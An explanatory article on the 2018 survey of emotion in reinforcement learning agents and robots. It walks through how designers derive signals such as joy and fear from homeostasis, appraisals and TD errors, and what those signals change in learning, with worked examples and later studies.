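# "Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots": the 2018 survey by Moerland, Broekens and Jonker

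## What the survey covers and how it classifies emotions in learning agents

*Emotion in reinforcement learning agents and robots*, by Thomas Moerland, Joost Broekens and Catholijn Jonker, surveys research on learning programs and robots that compute something their designers call an emotion. It covers 52 papers, and they present it as the first survey of its subject. The journal *Machine Learning* published it online on 25 August 2017 and in its February 2018 issue (volume 107, pages 443–480). All three belonged to the Interactive Intelligence group at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands.

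An emotion in this literature is a signal inside a machine. In the simulated robot that Gadanho and Hallam described in 1998, for example, fear comes from collisions and sadness from low energy. Moerland and colleagues do not claim that such a robot feels afraid. They cite a definition of human emotion that includes a subjective feeling, but they apply a narrower idea to machines, that emotions influence the choice of action and that processing them generally helps the individual function. As an illustration, they cite the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who found that people whose brain damage had impaired their emotional processing had problems at work and in social life.

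The survey addresses three groups of readers. For machine-learning researchers, emotions might help agents learn more efficiently. For people who work on human-robot interaction, an emotion signal could show users what state a robot is in and make them care about it. Researchers in affective modelling, who test theories of emotion by programming them, would gain learning agents that need few assumptions and run on many different tasks. According to the survey, researchers had worked on the topic for nearly 20 years, between the fields of machine learning and affective modelling, without a framework to connect their designs.

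### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In computing, the term covers a class of algorithms for long sequences of decisions. This meaning is related to, but broader than, the one psychologists may have in mind, which involves animals in short stimulus-response experiments.

Such a problem is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. The first two are a set of states $\mathcal{S}$ and a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$. A transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $r(s,a,s')$ gives the reward for that step. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is above 0 and at most 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much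 as the same reward now. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and battery level, the actions its possible moves, and the reward positive for each parcel delivered and negative for each collision.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that sets the probability of each action in each state. The value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards:

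$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \;\middle|\; \text{take } a \text{ in } s,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the first step, $r_2$ the reward for the second, and so on without end. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the randomness in both the policy and the world. In every state, the best policy picks the action with the highest value.

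The robot rarely knows the transition probabilities in advance, so it has to estimate values from experience. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, does this with one small correction per step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \delta = r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The temporal difference (TD) error $\delta$ measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the agent had estimated. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves in response. Suppose the robot values a left turn at a junction at 5. It turns left, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a place where the best action has an estimated value of 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the turn was worth $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, so $\delta$ is 5, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate from 5 to 5.5. Several of the surveyed designs use $\delta$ directly, treating a positive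 error as joy and a negative one as distress.

Q-learning is model-free, which means the agent stores the values of its actions but doesn't represent how the world works. A model-based agent also estimates the transition and reward functions from its history of states and actions, and can use them to plan ahead. This difference limits which emotions a designer can build. Moerland and colleagues suggest that surprise seems to require a model, because an agent without one makes no prediction about the next state that could turn out to be wrong.

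### Three theories of emotion

The survey takes its psychological vocabulary from three families of theory. Categorical theories assume a set of discrete basic emotions. The best-known list comes from Paul Ekman's work on facial expressions that people recognise across cultures: anger, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and disgust. Psychologists still disagree about which emotions are basic, and their proposals range from 2 to 18 emotions. Dimensional theories place every emotional state in a continuous space, usually with one axis for valence (how positive or negative the state is) and another for arousal (how activated the individual is). Fear and anger, for example, are both negative and high in arousal. Critics point out that dimensional theories have difficulty separating similar emotions such as anger and disgust.

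The third family, appraisal theory, explains an emotion by how someone evaluates an event on general dimensions such as novelty, control or relevance to a goal. In this theory, people become angry when they judge that an event harms their goals, hold someone else responsible and feel some power over the situation. This description is already close to a set of rules that a program could follow. According to the survey, appraisal theory does not explain well where appraisals come from or what emotion is for.

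The theories conflict only partly, because appraisal theory is mostly about how emotions arise and categorical theory is mostly about the behaviour that follows, such as avoidance in fear. Neuroscience gave the authors a reason to look for both the origins of emotion and its effects on behaviour in a reward-driven learning loop. They cite, for example, a 1983 report of "error neurons", which respond mainly when an expected reward fails to arrive. A TD error turns negative in roughly the same situation.

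### How the authors chose the papers

Moerland and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "Emotion" combined with "Reinforcement Learning" and "Computational", and for "Emotion" combined with "Markov Decision Process". They scanned the abstracts for work that involved both emotion and learning, and read the whole article when in doubt. They also checked all the papers citing several core works, including Gadanho and Hallam's 2001 article on robot learning and a 2007 article by Broekens and two co-authors.

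Both search strings contain "emotion", and neither contains "affect" or "mood". A paper that used only those other words could still be found by following citations, and one of the starting points for that was a 2007 article by Broekens with "affect" in its title. The survey may therefore have missed few such papers, but nobody can measure how many, because it does not report how many papers the searches returned or how many the authors rejected.

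The survey's tables generally include a system if its designers used the word "emotion" for some part of it. This rule is workable, but it means that one agent can be included and another with nearly the same formula left out because researchers gave their signals different names. For example, researchers on curiosity in RL had already written formulas for novelty and surprise that look much like appraisals. Moerland and colleagues use several of these formulas as illustrations but leave the papers out of the tables.

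Moerland, Broekens and Jonker single out one earlier comparison, a 2012 study in which Rumbell and colleagues examined emotion models in twelve agents. That study did not concentrate on agents that learn. The survey by Moerland and colleagues covers more systems but concentrates on reinforcement learning, and within it on methods that estimate values rather than methods that adjust a policy directly.

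### A critic inside the agent

The diagram that organises the survey comes from work on motivation. In the textbook picture of RL, a "critic" in the environment observes what the agent does and sends it a reward. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, noted that animals have no such external critic. An animal's reward signal comes from processes in its own brain, which monitor the state of its body as well as the world. Chentanez and colleagues therefore split the environment into external and internal parts and put the critic in the internal part. In a variant of the same paper, Singh, Barto and Chentanez include blood sugar, memories and accumulated knowledge in the internal state. An external stimulus such as a pat on the head can still be rewarding, because the internal environment turns it into reward.

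Moerland and colleagues keep this layout and mark where designers have attached emotions to it. In the delivery robot, the critic receives sensations, such as the sight of a charging station. It combines them with the robot's homeostatic variables, internal quantities such as battery level that should stay near a set point, and may also use the robot's model of the world. It then outputs a state and a reward, so charging at 20 percent battery can bring a large reward and charging at 100 percent none. The learning part of the robot receives this output. It consists of an "adaptive critic", which estimates values but, despite its name, doesn't produce rewards, and an "actor", which picks the next action. Ordinary RL is the special case in which the critic passes an external reward through unchanged.

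Along this route, an emotion signal can start at the homeostatic variables, the model of the world, the rewards and values, or directly at the sensors, and it can take effect at several points. The classification is essentially based on where the signal starts, the type of emotion, and where the signal takes effect. The survey calls the process that produces the signal "emotion elicitation" and what the signal then changes or communicates "emotion function".

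| Part of the classification | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion elicitation | Homeostasis and extrinsic motivation | The signal comes from internal needs, such as a low battery |
| | Appraisal and intrinsic motivation | It comes from the agent's history and its model of the world, as with novelty |
| | Value and reward | It comes from rewards, value estimates or the TD error |
| | Hard-wired | The designer links sensor input straight to an emotion |
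| Emotion type | Categorical | Named emotions such as joy or fear |
| | Dimensional | A position on axes such as valence and arousal |
| Emotion function | Reward modification | The emotion adds a term to the reward |
| | State modification | The emotion becomes part of the state the agent learns about |
| | Meta-learning | The emotion adjusts settings such as the learning rate |
| | Action selection | The emotion influences which action the agent picks |
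| | Epiphenomenon | The agent's own learning and action stay the same, though an observer may learn something |

The survey classifies appraisal theory, one of the three theories from psychology, under emotion elicitation rather than emotion type. This is because some appraisal-based agents compute novelty or control and use the result in learning without ever producing a quantity called fear or joy.

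Moerland and colleagues classify the individual systems in an overview with 44 entries, some of which group several papers by one team. If each entry is counted under the first source it lists, 16 derive emotion from value or reward, 11 from appraisal, 9 from hard-wired links and 7 from homeostasis, while one system's source is unclear. Named emotions appear in 24 entries and dimensions in 12, and 7 entries specify no type of emotion.

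These counts depend on how the survey draws its categories, which Moerland and colleagues acknowledge overlap. One robot, for example, derives fear from both pain and novelty, so it falls under two sources. Two of the headings also join ideas from different fields. The survey groups extrinsic reward with homeostasis and intrinsic reward with appraisal because designers had often used them together. Extrinsic reward depends on the content of what the agent observes, such as food or a charger, while intrinsic reward depends on the agent's history and model, so curiosity can arise in any state. The pairings are best read as a way to organize the survey, since Moerland and colleagues stress that the paired terms are not synonyms and leave the psychological question of how far the ideas coincide to others.

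### What the survey leaves out

The survey excludes work that uses human emotion as a teaching signal, though it mentions Broekens's 2007 finding that emotional feedback from a person could speed up an agent's learning in a simple grid world. Some of the hard-wired systems it covers detect a person's emotion and let it influence the robot's own. If the robot's emotion then affects its learning, this comes very close to teaching by emotional feedback. The survey also mentions, but does not classify, agents built on hand-written symbolic rules and emotional agents that use other kinds of machine learning.

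In most of these systems, the designer defines the emotions in advance and ties each one to some quantity in the learning problem, so the agent does not learn the definitions. In the preprint of May 2017, Moerland and colleagues wrote that emotions are "hooked on characteristics of the MDP", such as its value and transition functions. If joy is defined as a positive TD error, that definition stays fixed, but the signal changes as the agent's value estimates change. A reward that at first produced a large error produces almost none once the agent predicts it well. If outcomes are partly random, the signal can continue even after learning ends, because single steps still turn out better or worse than average.

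Moerland and colleagues found only two exceptions. Sequeira and colleagues used genetic programming, a search method modelled on evolution, to find which appraisal dimensions an agent needed. Williams and colleagues trained two nodes in a navigating robot's control system and named them "happy" and "fear" only after seeing what activated each one and how it changed the robot's driving.

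## How an emotion is produced in the agent

### Bodily needs

In a homeostatic design, each internal quantity, such as energy or water, falls slightly with every action and rises when the agent consumes the right resource. The designer gives each variable $h_i$ a set point $h_i^*$ and a weight $\theta_i$ for its importance. In the notation of Moerland and colleagues, the total drive $D$ and the well-being $W$ at time $t$ are

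$$D_t = \sum_i \theta_i\,|h_i^* - h_{i,t}|, \qquad W_t = K - D_t$$

where $K$ is a constant. Suppose both set points are 10 and a robot eats. Its energy goes from 6 to 9, while its water falls from 9 to 8. The two drives were 4 and 1 and are now 1 and 2, so with equal weights the total falls from 5 to 3 and well-being rises by 2. Salichs and Malfaz, who worked on a social robot called Maggie, labelled such a rise happiness and a fall unhappiness. The label depends on the weights. If water counted four times as much as energy, total drive would go from 8 to 9 and the same meal would count as unhappiness.

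Gadanho and Hallam instead tied each named emotion to a few variables. Their simulated robot had variables for hunger, pain, restlessness and temperature. Pain rose with collisions, restlessness rose when the robot made no progress, and temperature rose with heavy use of the motors. Falling hunger or frequent motor use produced happiness, and high restlessness produced anger. Collisions produced fear, but less of it when the robot was hungry or restless. In *Emotion-triggered Learning for Autonomous Robots* (1998), they reported that emotions could help detect the relevant events in a learning task.

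Gadanho (2002), in *Emotional and Cognitive Adaptation in Real Environments*, described a later version in which a simulated Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors, had to find energy in a maze, avoid collisions and keep moving. Each of its three homeostatic variables (energy, welfare and activity) could be in a target, recovery or danger state. Happiness meant that a variable had reached its target state or that a cue predicted it would, and sadness meant an actual or predicted loss of that state. A variable that had left its target state had to become optimal again before it counted as recovered, so small fluctuations near the boundary did not make the robot switch repeatedly between emotions.

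Some of these systems define happiness as a level and others as a change. A robot with a nearly empty battery that has just begun to charge is happy under Salichs and Malfaz's rule, which is based on change, but not under Goerke's 2006 design, which requires all drives to be low.

Researchers have continued to study homeostatic agents, mostly to develop a theory of reward. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward for an outcome as the fall in drive that it causes, so eating brings a hungry agent a positive reward and an overfed one a negative reward. Salichs and Malfaz called this fall in drive happiness, but Yoshida and colleagues use it to explain where rewards come from, which standard RL leaves to the designer. They restate a proof that, with discounting, an agent that maximises these rewards also minimises its future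 deviations from the set points.

The effect of a meal on drive also depends on how distance is measured. If an agent is 4 units short of energy and eats a meal worth 3, the weighted sum above falls by 3 however thirsty the agent is. With straight-line (Euclidean) distance, drive falls by 3 if the agent has enough water but by only about 1.5 if it is also 4 units short of water. Yoshida and colleagues note that animals show this kind of competition between needs. They also cite extensions to deep learning agents that take in images and control continuous movements, and one to a physical robot.

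Moerland, Broekens and Jonker describe a simulation in which an agent learned that a bell predicted cold and began to shiver at the bell, which raised its temperature before the cold arrived. If the agent is at its set point when the bell rings, shivering increases its drive, so the well-being formula gives unhappiness even though shivering is the best available action. This makes it awkward to read a change in well-being as happiness. The formula has no term for what the agent expects to happen later.

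### History and a model of the world

Appraisal-based designs compute scores from the agent's history and its model of the world. Two of the simplest are

$$\zeta_{\text{relevance}} = \frac{1}{1+\hat d}, \qquad \zeta_{\text{recency}} = 1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

where $\hat d$ is the estimated number of steps to the goal and $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last visited its current location. A robot that is four steps from its charger, in a corridor it last crossed ten steps ago, gets a relevance of 0.2 and a recency of 0.9. One step from the charger, relevance is 0.5, and at the charger it is 1. Despite its name, recency is high for places the robot has not visited for a long time.

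Researchers on curiosity have supplied more elaborate formulas. Hester and Stone measured the novelty of a state and action by the distance to the most similar pair in the agent's history $g$. They measured uncertainty by training several models on different samples of the same experience and adding up the disagreement between their predictions. Houthooft and colleagues measured curiosity or surprise by how far a new observation changes the model:

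$$\zeta_{\text{novelty}}(s,a) = \min_{(s_i,a_i)\in g} \lVert (s,a)-(s_i,a_i)\rVert_1$$

$$\zeta_{\text{uncertainty}}(s,a) = \sum_{i\neq j} D_{KL}\big[T_i(s'|s,a)\,\|\,T_j(s'|s,a)\big]$$

$$\zeta_{\text{surprise}}(s,a,s') = D_{KL}\big[T(\omega|g,a,s')\,\|\,T(\omega|g)\big]$$

Here $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\omega$ stands for the model's parameters. If a door opens at random half the time, the agent still can't predict whether it will open after a thousand attempts. Yet all three scores are close to zero, because the door is familiar, the models all predict a 50 percent chance, and one more attempt barely changes them.

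The main difficulty with this approach is that psychologists describe appraisals in words, and programmers have turned the same word into different quantities. "Control" is the clearest case in the survey. Sequeira and colleagues made control high in states the agent had visited often, and Williams and colleagues made it high when the agent had succeeded more often than it had failed. Marinier and Laird used the absence of obstacles. Si and colleagues made it high when a better state was close by, and Kim and Kwon when choosing an action reduced the uncertainty about what would follow. A robot that keeps returning to a dead end and failing there has high control by Sequeira's measure and low control by Williams's.

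In *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion*, Broekens describes two formulas for control that conflict in a similar way. One compares the value of the current situation with that of the next, as a sign of how completely the agent has learned its task. The other takes the gap between the best and worst next situations, as a sign of how much freedom of choice the agent has. In a well-learned corridor where every move leads somewhere equally good, the first formula gives high control because the agent has learned everything, and the second gives low control because its choice doesn't matter. Broekens considers the two formulas equally plausible. Appraisal theory uses a sense of power over the situation to explain anger, so two agents that follow the same theory but use different formulas could become angry in different situations.

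### Rewards and value estimates

Agents that learn by RL already compute rewards, values and TD errors, so an emotion signal based on them needs little extra machinery. In *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker defined joy and distress by

$$J = \big(r_t + V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})\big)\,(1-P)$$

where $V$ is the value of a state and $P$ is the probability that the last action would lead to the state that followed. The first bracket is a TD error without discounting, and the second reduces the signal when the outcome was likely. An improvement of 2 counts as a joy of 1.8 if the outcome had a 10 percent chance, and 0.2 if it had a 90 percent chance. Hope and fear are simply the value of the current state, hope when it is positive and fear when it is negative. Broekens, Jacobs and Jonker (2015), in *A reinforcement learning model of joy, distress,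 hope and fear*, kept this definition in the journal version.

Jacobs and colleagues argued that an emotional label fits a signal to the extent that the signal behaves like that emotion in people and animals. They ran an agent in a maze and compared the results with findings from psychology. Joy and distress appeared before hope and fear, much as infants show distress and pleasure months before fear. Joy weakened when the agent received the same reward repeatedly, fear faded over time, and more randomness in the task strengthened joy and distress. They could not confirm the prediction that lower expectations reduce hope and intensify joy or distress.

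Some of these successes are weak evidence because they follow from how the algorithm works. If an agent's values all start at zero, hope and fear stay at zero until a TD error changes a value, so joy or distress has to come first. Joy also had to fade, because it is the designer's label for a TD error, and TD errors shrink as the agent learns.

Later work by the same group used the TD error itself to model joy and distress. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 and moves from a state it values at 4 to one it values at 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error is $1 + 0.9 \times 5 - 4 = 1.5$, which counts as joy.

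An advantage of this definition is that the error stays the same if the designer adds 1 to every reward in a task that never ends. Once the agent has relearned its values, each is higher by $1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 10$. The two states are now worth 14 and 15, and the error is $2 + 0.9 \times 15 - 14 = 1.5$, as before. But a state that was worth −4 is now worth 6, so under the 2014 definition the agent's fear has turned into hope, although its situation and best course of action are the same. In tasks that end, the added reward can also change behaviour, because the agent collects more of it by keeping the task going.

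The value of a state has another drawback as a measure of hope or fear, which is that it averages over good and bad futures. Take a robot that faces an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 10, after which its task ends. The state is worth zero, so the 2014 model produces neither emotion. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2016), in *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two possibilities by having the agent simulate its future. They relied on the belief-desire theory of the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein, in which the intensity of an emotion is the probability of an event multiplied by its desirability. Hope in the current state $s_0$ is

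$$H(s_0) = \max_{s'} \left[\sum_{g \to s'} p(g)\,\Big(R(g) + \gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s_0)\Big)\right]^{+}$$

The sum covers every simulated path $g$ that leads to a future state $s'$. Each path has a probability $p(g)$, a length $d$ and a discounted reward $R(g)$ along the way. The large bracket is how much better the path would turn out than the agent currently expects, and the plus sign means hope is zero if the result is negative. Fear takes the minimum instead and keeps only negative results. The robot in the example has a hope of 5 and a fear of −5, and it can report which event each one concerns. Because the formula compares values, adding a constant to all rewards in a task that never ends leaves both signals unchanged.

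Three small tasks tested the model. In a simulated taxi, dropping off the passenger failed 30 percent of the time. The agent first completed a delivery at around step 400 but showed no hope, because it estimated from its limited experience that success was certain. Hope appeared about a hundred steps later, after a drop-off had failed. In a version of Pacman, hope was highest just before corners, where the agent might find no ghost on the other side, and low right next to the prize, which the agent almost fully expected to get.

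In a task with a cliff, an agent that searched only two steps ahead, or simulated only 15 futures, sometimes failed to detect the cliff from three or four steps away. Fear also depended on how the agent chose its actions. An agent that occasionally acted at random was most afraid at the edge, since a random step could take it over. An agent that rarely chose actions it valued poorly was more afraid further away. In early versions, the penalty for falling was too small compared with the penalty for each step, and at a distance the agent feared a step backwards more than the cliff. Moerland and colleagues judged the signals by whether they looked plausible in these tasks, and left tests with people to later work.

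Other designs use slower or simpler signals. Broekens and two co-authors derived a positive or negative mood from the ratio between short-term and long-term average reward. Salichs and Malfaz defined the robot Maggie's fear in a state as the worst value it had ever associated with that state, so Maggie remembered places where something bad had happened. A few designers treated the reward itself as the emotion.

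### A comparison with what people report

In *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (2026), Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues at Duke University tested which of these quantities best matches human feeling. Participants repeatedly chose between two pictures, each linked to wins and losses of money. They saw what both pictures would have paid and regularly rated how good or bad they felt.

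Three theories could explain those ratings. Feeling may depend on the reward, on the prediction error (the reward compared with what the person expected), or on a counterfactual comparison (the reward compared with what the other choice would have paid). All three theories predict that people feel better after winning more, so Parr and colleagues estimated the separate effects of obtained, expected and forgone rewards, and looked for the mixture of theories that best reproduced the whole pattern.

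| Share of the effects that each theory explained | First study (101 people recruited) | Second study (191 people recruited) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Counterfactual comparison | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Reward | 0.18 | 0.71 |

All three contributed in both studies, but the sizes of their contributions changed drastically. The first study asked people how they felt in general, and the second asked how a particular picture or payment made them feel, which may have drawn attention to the payment. The studies also used different tasks. Parr and colleagues conclude that the relative importance of the three remains unsettled. They measured only how pleasant the feeling was, not whether it was joy, hope or relief.

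The results only partly support designers who base joy on the TD error. People's ratings also depended on the reward itself, so a constant bonus would probably make them feel better even after they came to expect it. The TD error would not reflect that expected bonus. None of the value and reward methods listed in the survey compares the outcome with that of the option not taken, which an ordinary Q-learning agent never observes.

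A third study, with 421 people, found that feelings helped predict later choices beyond what the money won predicted. Parr (2026), in the dissertation *Affect, Learning, and Choice*, then ran classical conditioning experiments, which gave initial evidence that pleasantness follows how good a stimulus is compared with some reference point, rather than how strongly it reinforces behaviour. If that holds up, it counts against treating joy as identical to the TD error, the signal that drives learning in these agents.

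### Hard-wired rules

Tsankova derived frustration from a robot's collision detector, with no internal variable for pain or damage in between. Ayesh connected inputs to emotions with fuzzy logic, a method for writing rules whose conditions can be partly true. In a system by Ficocelli and colleagues, the robot's previous emotion also influences the next one. This makes the changes smoother but doesn't explain how the first emotion arises.

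Moerland and colleagues find these rules the least informative of the four approaches. The rules apply to fewer tasks, and they do not help explain how emotion might arise in a learning agent, because the designer has already decided which input produces which emotion. Homeostatic designs can differ little from them, though. In Gadanho and Hallam's robot, collisions caused pain and pain caused fear, and a person wrote both links as well.

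### Named emotions and dimensions

Designers mostly work with named emotions. In the survey's lists, joy appears in 18 papers, fear in 14, sadness in 13, anger in 11 and surprise in only 3. Among papers that use emotional dimensions, 10 include valence, 6 include arousal, and only one, by Hoey and colleagues, also includes control. Valence is easy to derive from reward, but arousal has no equally obvious source, and designers have derived it from pain, overall well-being and how long a stimulus lasts.

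The common named emotions do not belong to any one source:

| Emotion | From bodily needs | From history and model | From reward and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Rising well-being | Reaching the goal | Positive TD error |
| Fear | Pain | Novelty, in combination with pain | Anticipated negative TD error |
| Anger | Hunger while away from home with energy to spare | No progress | Shrinking positive reward |

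Hope is an exception, found mainly in value-based systems, because it requires an estimate of the future. The variety could mean that an emotion such as fear has several causes, as it does in people, and a few designers combine sources. It could also mean that the word "fear" does little to constrain what a designer builds. Anger is some reason to suspect this second explanation. In appraisal theory, anger involves holding someone responsible, but Broekens points out that RL agents have no built-in concept of agency. Most of the anger in the table is closer to frustration. Several papers also don't explain how their systems connect inputs to emotions, so other researchers cannot reproduce the systems.

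The survey pairs homeostasis with extrinsic motivation and appraisal with intrinsic motivation, which works for hunger and novelty but less well elsewhere. Restlessness is a homeostatic variable, yet it depends on the robot's lack of progress rather than on an external resource. A delivery robot's reward for each parcel is extrinsic, but it need not fade after the tenth parcel as the reward for food does. Relevance counts as an appraisal, but an agent can't compute it without a goal, which is often an external resource such as a charger.

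The pairs conflate whether a signal depends on a particular resource with whether it fades once the agent has had enough. Moerland and colleagues doubt that curiosity and similar signals fade in this way, and say they tend to disagree with Singh and colleagues here. Yoshida and colleagues treat the two kinds of motivation as complementary parts of one agent, whose curiosity helps it find food it doesn't yet know about when it is hungry.

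## What the emotion changes, and what the experiments showed

Designers can use a signal such as fear or novelty to alter an agent's reward, its state, the settings of its learning algorithm (meta-learning) or its choice of action, or they can simply display it on a robot's face. If each of the survey's 44 entries is counted under the first function it lists, 11 use emotion for reward modification, 11 for action selection, 6 for meta-learning and 5 for state modification. Another 10 treat emotion as an epiphenomenon, and one system's function is unclear.

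### Adding emotion to the reward

In reward modification, the agent learns from the sum of two rewards:

$$r_t = \tilde r_t + r^{\circ}_t$$

Here $\tilde r_t$ is the external reward for the task and $r^{\circ}_t$ is an internal reward based on emotion. In homeostatic designs, the internal reward is often the increase in well-being. In appraisal-based designs, it is a weighted sum of scores such as relevance and recency. Sequeira and colleagues searched for the weights that best helped the agent reach its goal.

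In 2008, Marinier and Laird tested an agent in a maze. Its reward was the sum of its appraisals, which included suddenness, control and relevance to the goal. The agent learned the maze in fewer episodes than one without emotion. Marinier's doctoral thesis, *A Computational Unification of Cognitive Control, Emotion, and Learning*, presents this use of emotion as an intrinsic motivator and extends the model to set the learning and exploration rates automatically.

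The comparison in the maze was uneven, though, because the relevance score used an estimate of the distance to the goal, which the agent without emotion did not have. Rewards for getting closer guide an agent from its first step, whereas an agent rewarded only at the exit must first find it by chance. Moerland and colleagues make this objection to both Marinier and Laird's work and Sequeira's, although they add that the estimate did not always increase with the true distance. The faster learning may therefore have come from the extra information, whether or not that information had anything to do with emotion.

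Extra reward can also change which behaviour is best. The survey refers to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell on adding rewards, a technique called reward shaping, but does not discuss the paper's main result. Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged in every task if it has the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$, the potential, is any function that gives each state a score. The agent gains the score of the state it enters and loses the score of the state it leaves, so it can't profit from standing still or going round in circles. For a bonus of any other form, there are tasks in which it changes the best policy.

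A plain appraisal bonus doesn't have this form. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 is one step from a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Each step also gives a bonus of $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance to the goal after the step. Entering the goal gives the agent a bonus of 1 plus the goal reward of 1, for a total of 2. Waiting where it is forever gives 0.5 per step, for a discounted total of $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$, so the best policy with the bonus is never to reach the goal.

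Using the same score as a potential solves the problem, provided the end of the episode has a potential of zero. Entering the goal then gives a reward of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Each step of waiting gives $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.5 = -0.05$, for a discounted total of −0.5 if the agent waits forever. Entering is therefore better by 1, the same as without the bonus.

A larger goal reward would also have worked in this example, since a goal worth 10 makes entering worth 11. But the designer would have to rebalance the two rewards for each new task. The bonus is less of a problem for many homeostatic agents, because their whole task is to keep well-being high and they have no separate goal for it to distort.

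### Making emotion part of the state

In state modification, the agent learns different action values for the same situation depending on its emotion. Some designers write these values as $Q(s,a,e)$, where $e$ is the emotion. Castro-González, Malfaz and Salichs (2013), in *An autonomous social robot in fear*, tested the idea on Maggie, a wheeled robot with touch sensors and speech recognition. Maggie's state normally included its most urgent need. When fear was stronger than every other need, fear took that need's place in the state, so Maggie learned separately what to do when afraid.

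Two people took turns approaching the robot, Maggie. Perico always stroked or complimented it. Alvaro usually did the same, but in 5 of 37 interactions during learning he hit or insulted it, which raised its need for friendly contact by 10 units each time. Interacting with him was still good on average, so ordinary Q-learning gave it a high value. Maggie's fear therefore depends on the worst remembered value instead. The robot treated a person's presence as dangerous once that value fell below −10. For Alvaro, this happened at the robot's 182nd action.

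Castro-González and colleagues did not program an escape response, but the robot Maggie learned to drive away from Alvaro, either to its charging station or to a CD player. In a second experiment, Alvaro chased Maggie and left only when he got bored, and the robot learned to stay still.

Each learning phase took about 700 actions, or more than seven hours. The team then switched learning off and compared a roughly 80-minute session with fear to one without it.

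| Measure | Without fear | With fear |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful interactions with Alvaro | 6 of 23 | 0 of 0 |
| Average well-being (ideal value 100) | 87.77 | 86.72 |
| Time with well-being between 85 and 100 | 65% | 69.5% |
| Time with no pressing need | 72% | 78% |

With fear, Maggie avoided harm by not interacting with Alvaro at all. The robot without fear had 17 harmless interactions with him as well as the 6 harmful ones. Average well-being was slightly lower with fear. Castro-González and colleagues explain that fear counts as an additional drive in the formula, so the two averages are not on quite the same scale. With one session per condition, differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

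Maggie's fear never fades, because the worst value it has stored can only fall. If Alvaro hit the robot in the first hour and was kind for days afterwards, it would still be afraid of him. Castro-González and colleagues compare this to post-traumatic stress and planned to make the fear more flexible.

### Tuning how the agent learns

In meta-learning, emotion adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Much of this work builds on Kenji Doya's proposal that four chemical messengers in the brain correspond to four quantities in RL. He linked dopamine to the TD error, serotonin to the discount factor, noradrenaline to the randomness of action choice, and acetylcholine to the learning rate.

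Two teams replaced the chemicals with emotions. Shi and colleagues used fear to set the learning rate, which controls how quickly the agent learns. Von Haugwitz and colleagues set the discount factor to one minus fear, so a more frightened agent gives less weight to future rewards. When fear is 0.5, a reward three steps away counts for only an eighth of its full value.

The navigating robot of Williams and colleagues (2015) learned the connections of its emotion nodes through training. The "happy" node responded to progress and control and made the robot drive faster, while the "fear" node responded to pain and novelty and made it drive more slowly. The robot had fewer collisions with fear switched on and found quicker routes with happiness switched on.

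A robot that slows down after a bump would probably hit fewer things whatever its designers called the signal. Comparing it with a robot that always drives at the slower speed would show whether the timing of the fear matters. Williams and colleagues tuned settings in the navigation algorithm rather than in value learning, so "meta-learning" is a loose description of what the emotion did.

### Choosing actions

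An agent has to balance exploitation, which means taking the action that looks best, against exploration, which means trying others. One common method is the softmax rule, which gives action $a$ the probability

$$P(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the choice is. With two actions valued at 1 and 0, the agent picks the better one 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, and 98 percent of the time at 0.25. An emotion that controls the temperature therefore controls how much the agent explores, without changing the action values.

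Broekens and two co-authors (2007) used their reward-based mood signal to set the temperature in small grid worlds. In one task the goal suddenly moved from one arm of a maze to the other, and in another the agent had to learn to prefer a large, late reward to a small, early one. According to the survey, emotional control of exploration shortened the time needed to reach the goal and to find the best solution. In a related design, mood determined how much the agent simulated before acting, which raised its average return.

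Hogewoning and colleagues, including Broekens, then combined this method with one by Schweighofer and Doya, which makes small random changes to the exploration settings and keeps those that help. The hybrid did not improve on the earlier methods. This result is valuable because it comes from a comparison with other emotional agents, while most researchers compared their agents only with one that had no emotion.

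Other designers use emotion to switch between whole sets of values. In a robot by Hasson and colleagues, frustration rises when the robot isn't making progress and triggers a switch to another target, which lets the robot escape when an obstacle blocks its way. Tsankova's simulated robot, which also used frustration to change its behaviour, reached its goal more often than a robot without emotion but needed more steps.

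### Signals for an observer

Kim and Kwon (2010) built a robot that played a question game with people. It expressed its appraisals through an animated face, its voice, moving ears and music, but the appraisals did not affect its learning. Participants found the emotional robot more pleasant and reported a stronger feeling of interaction. In a questionnaire, they also correctly identified some of the robot's appraisals.

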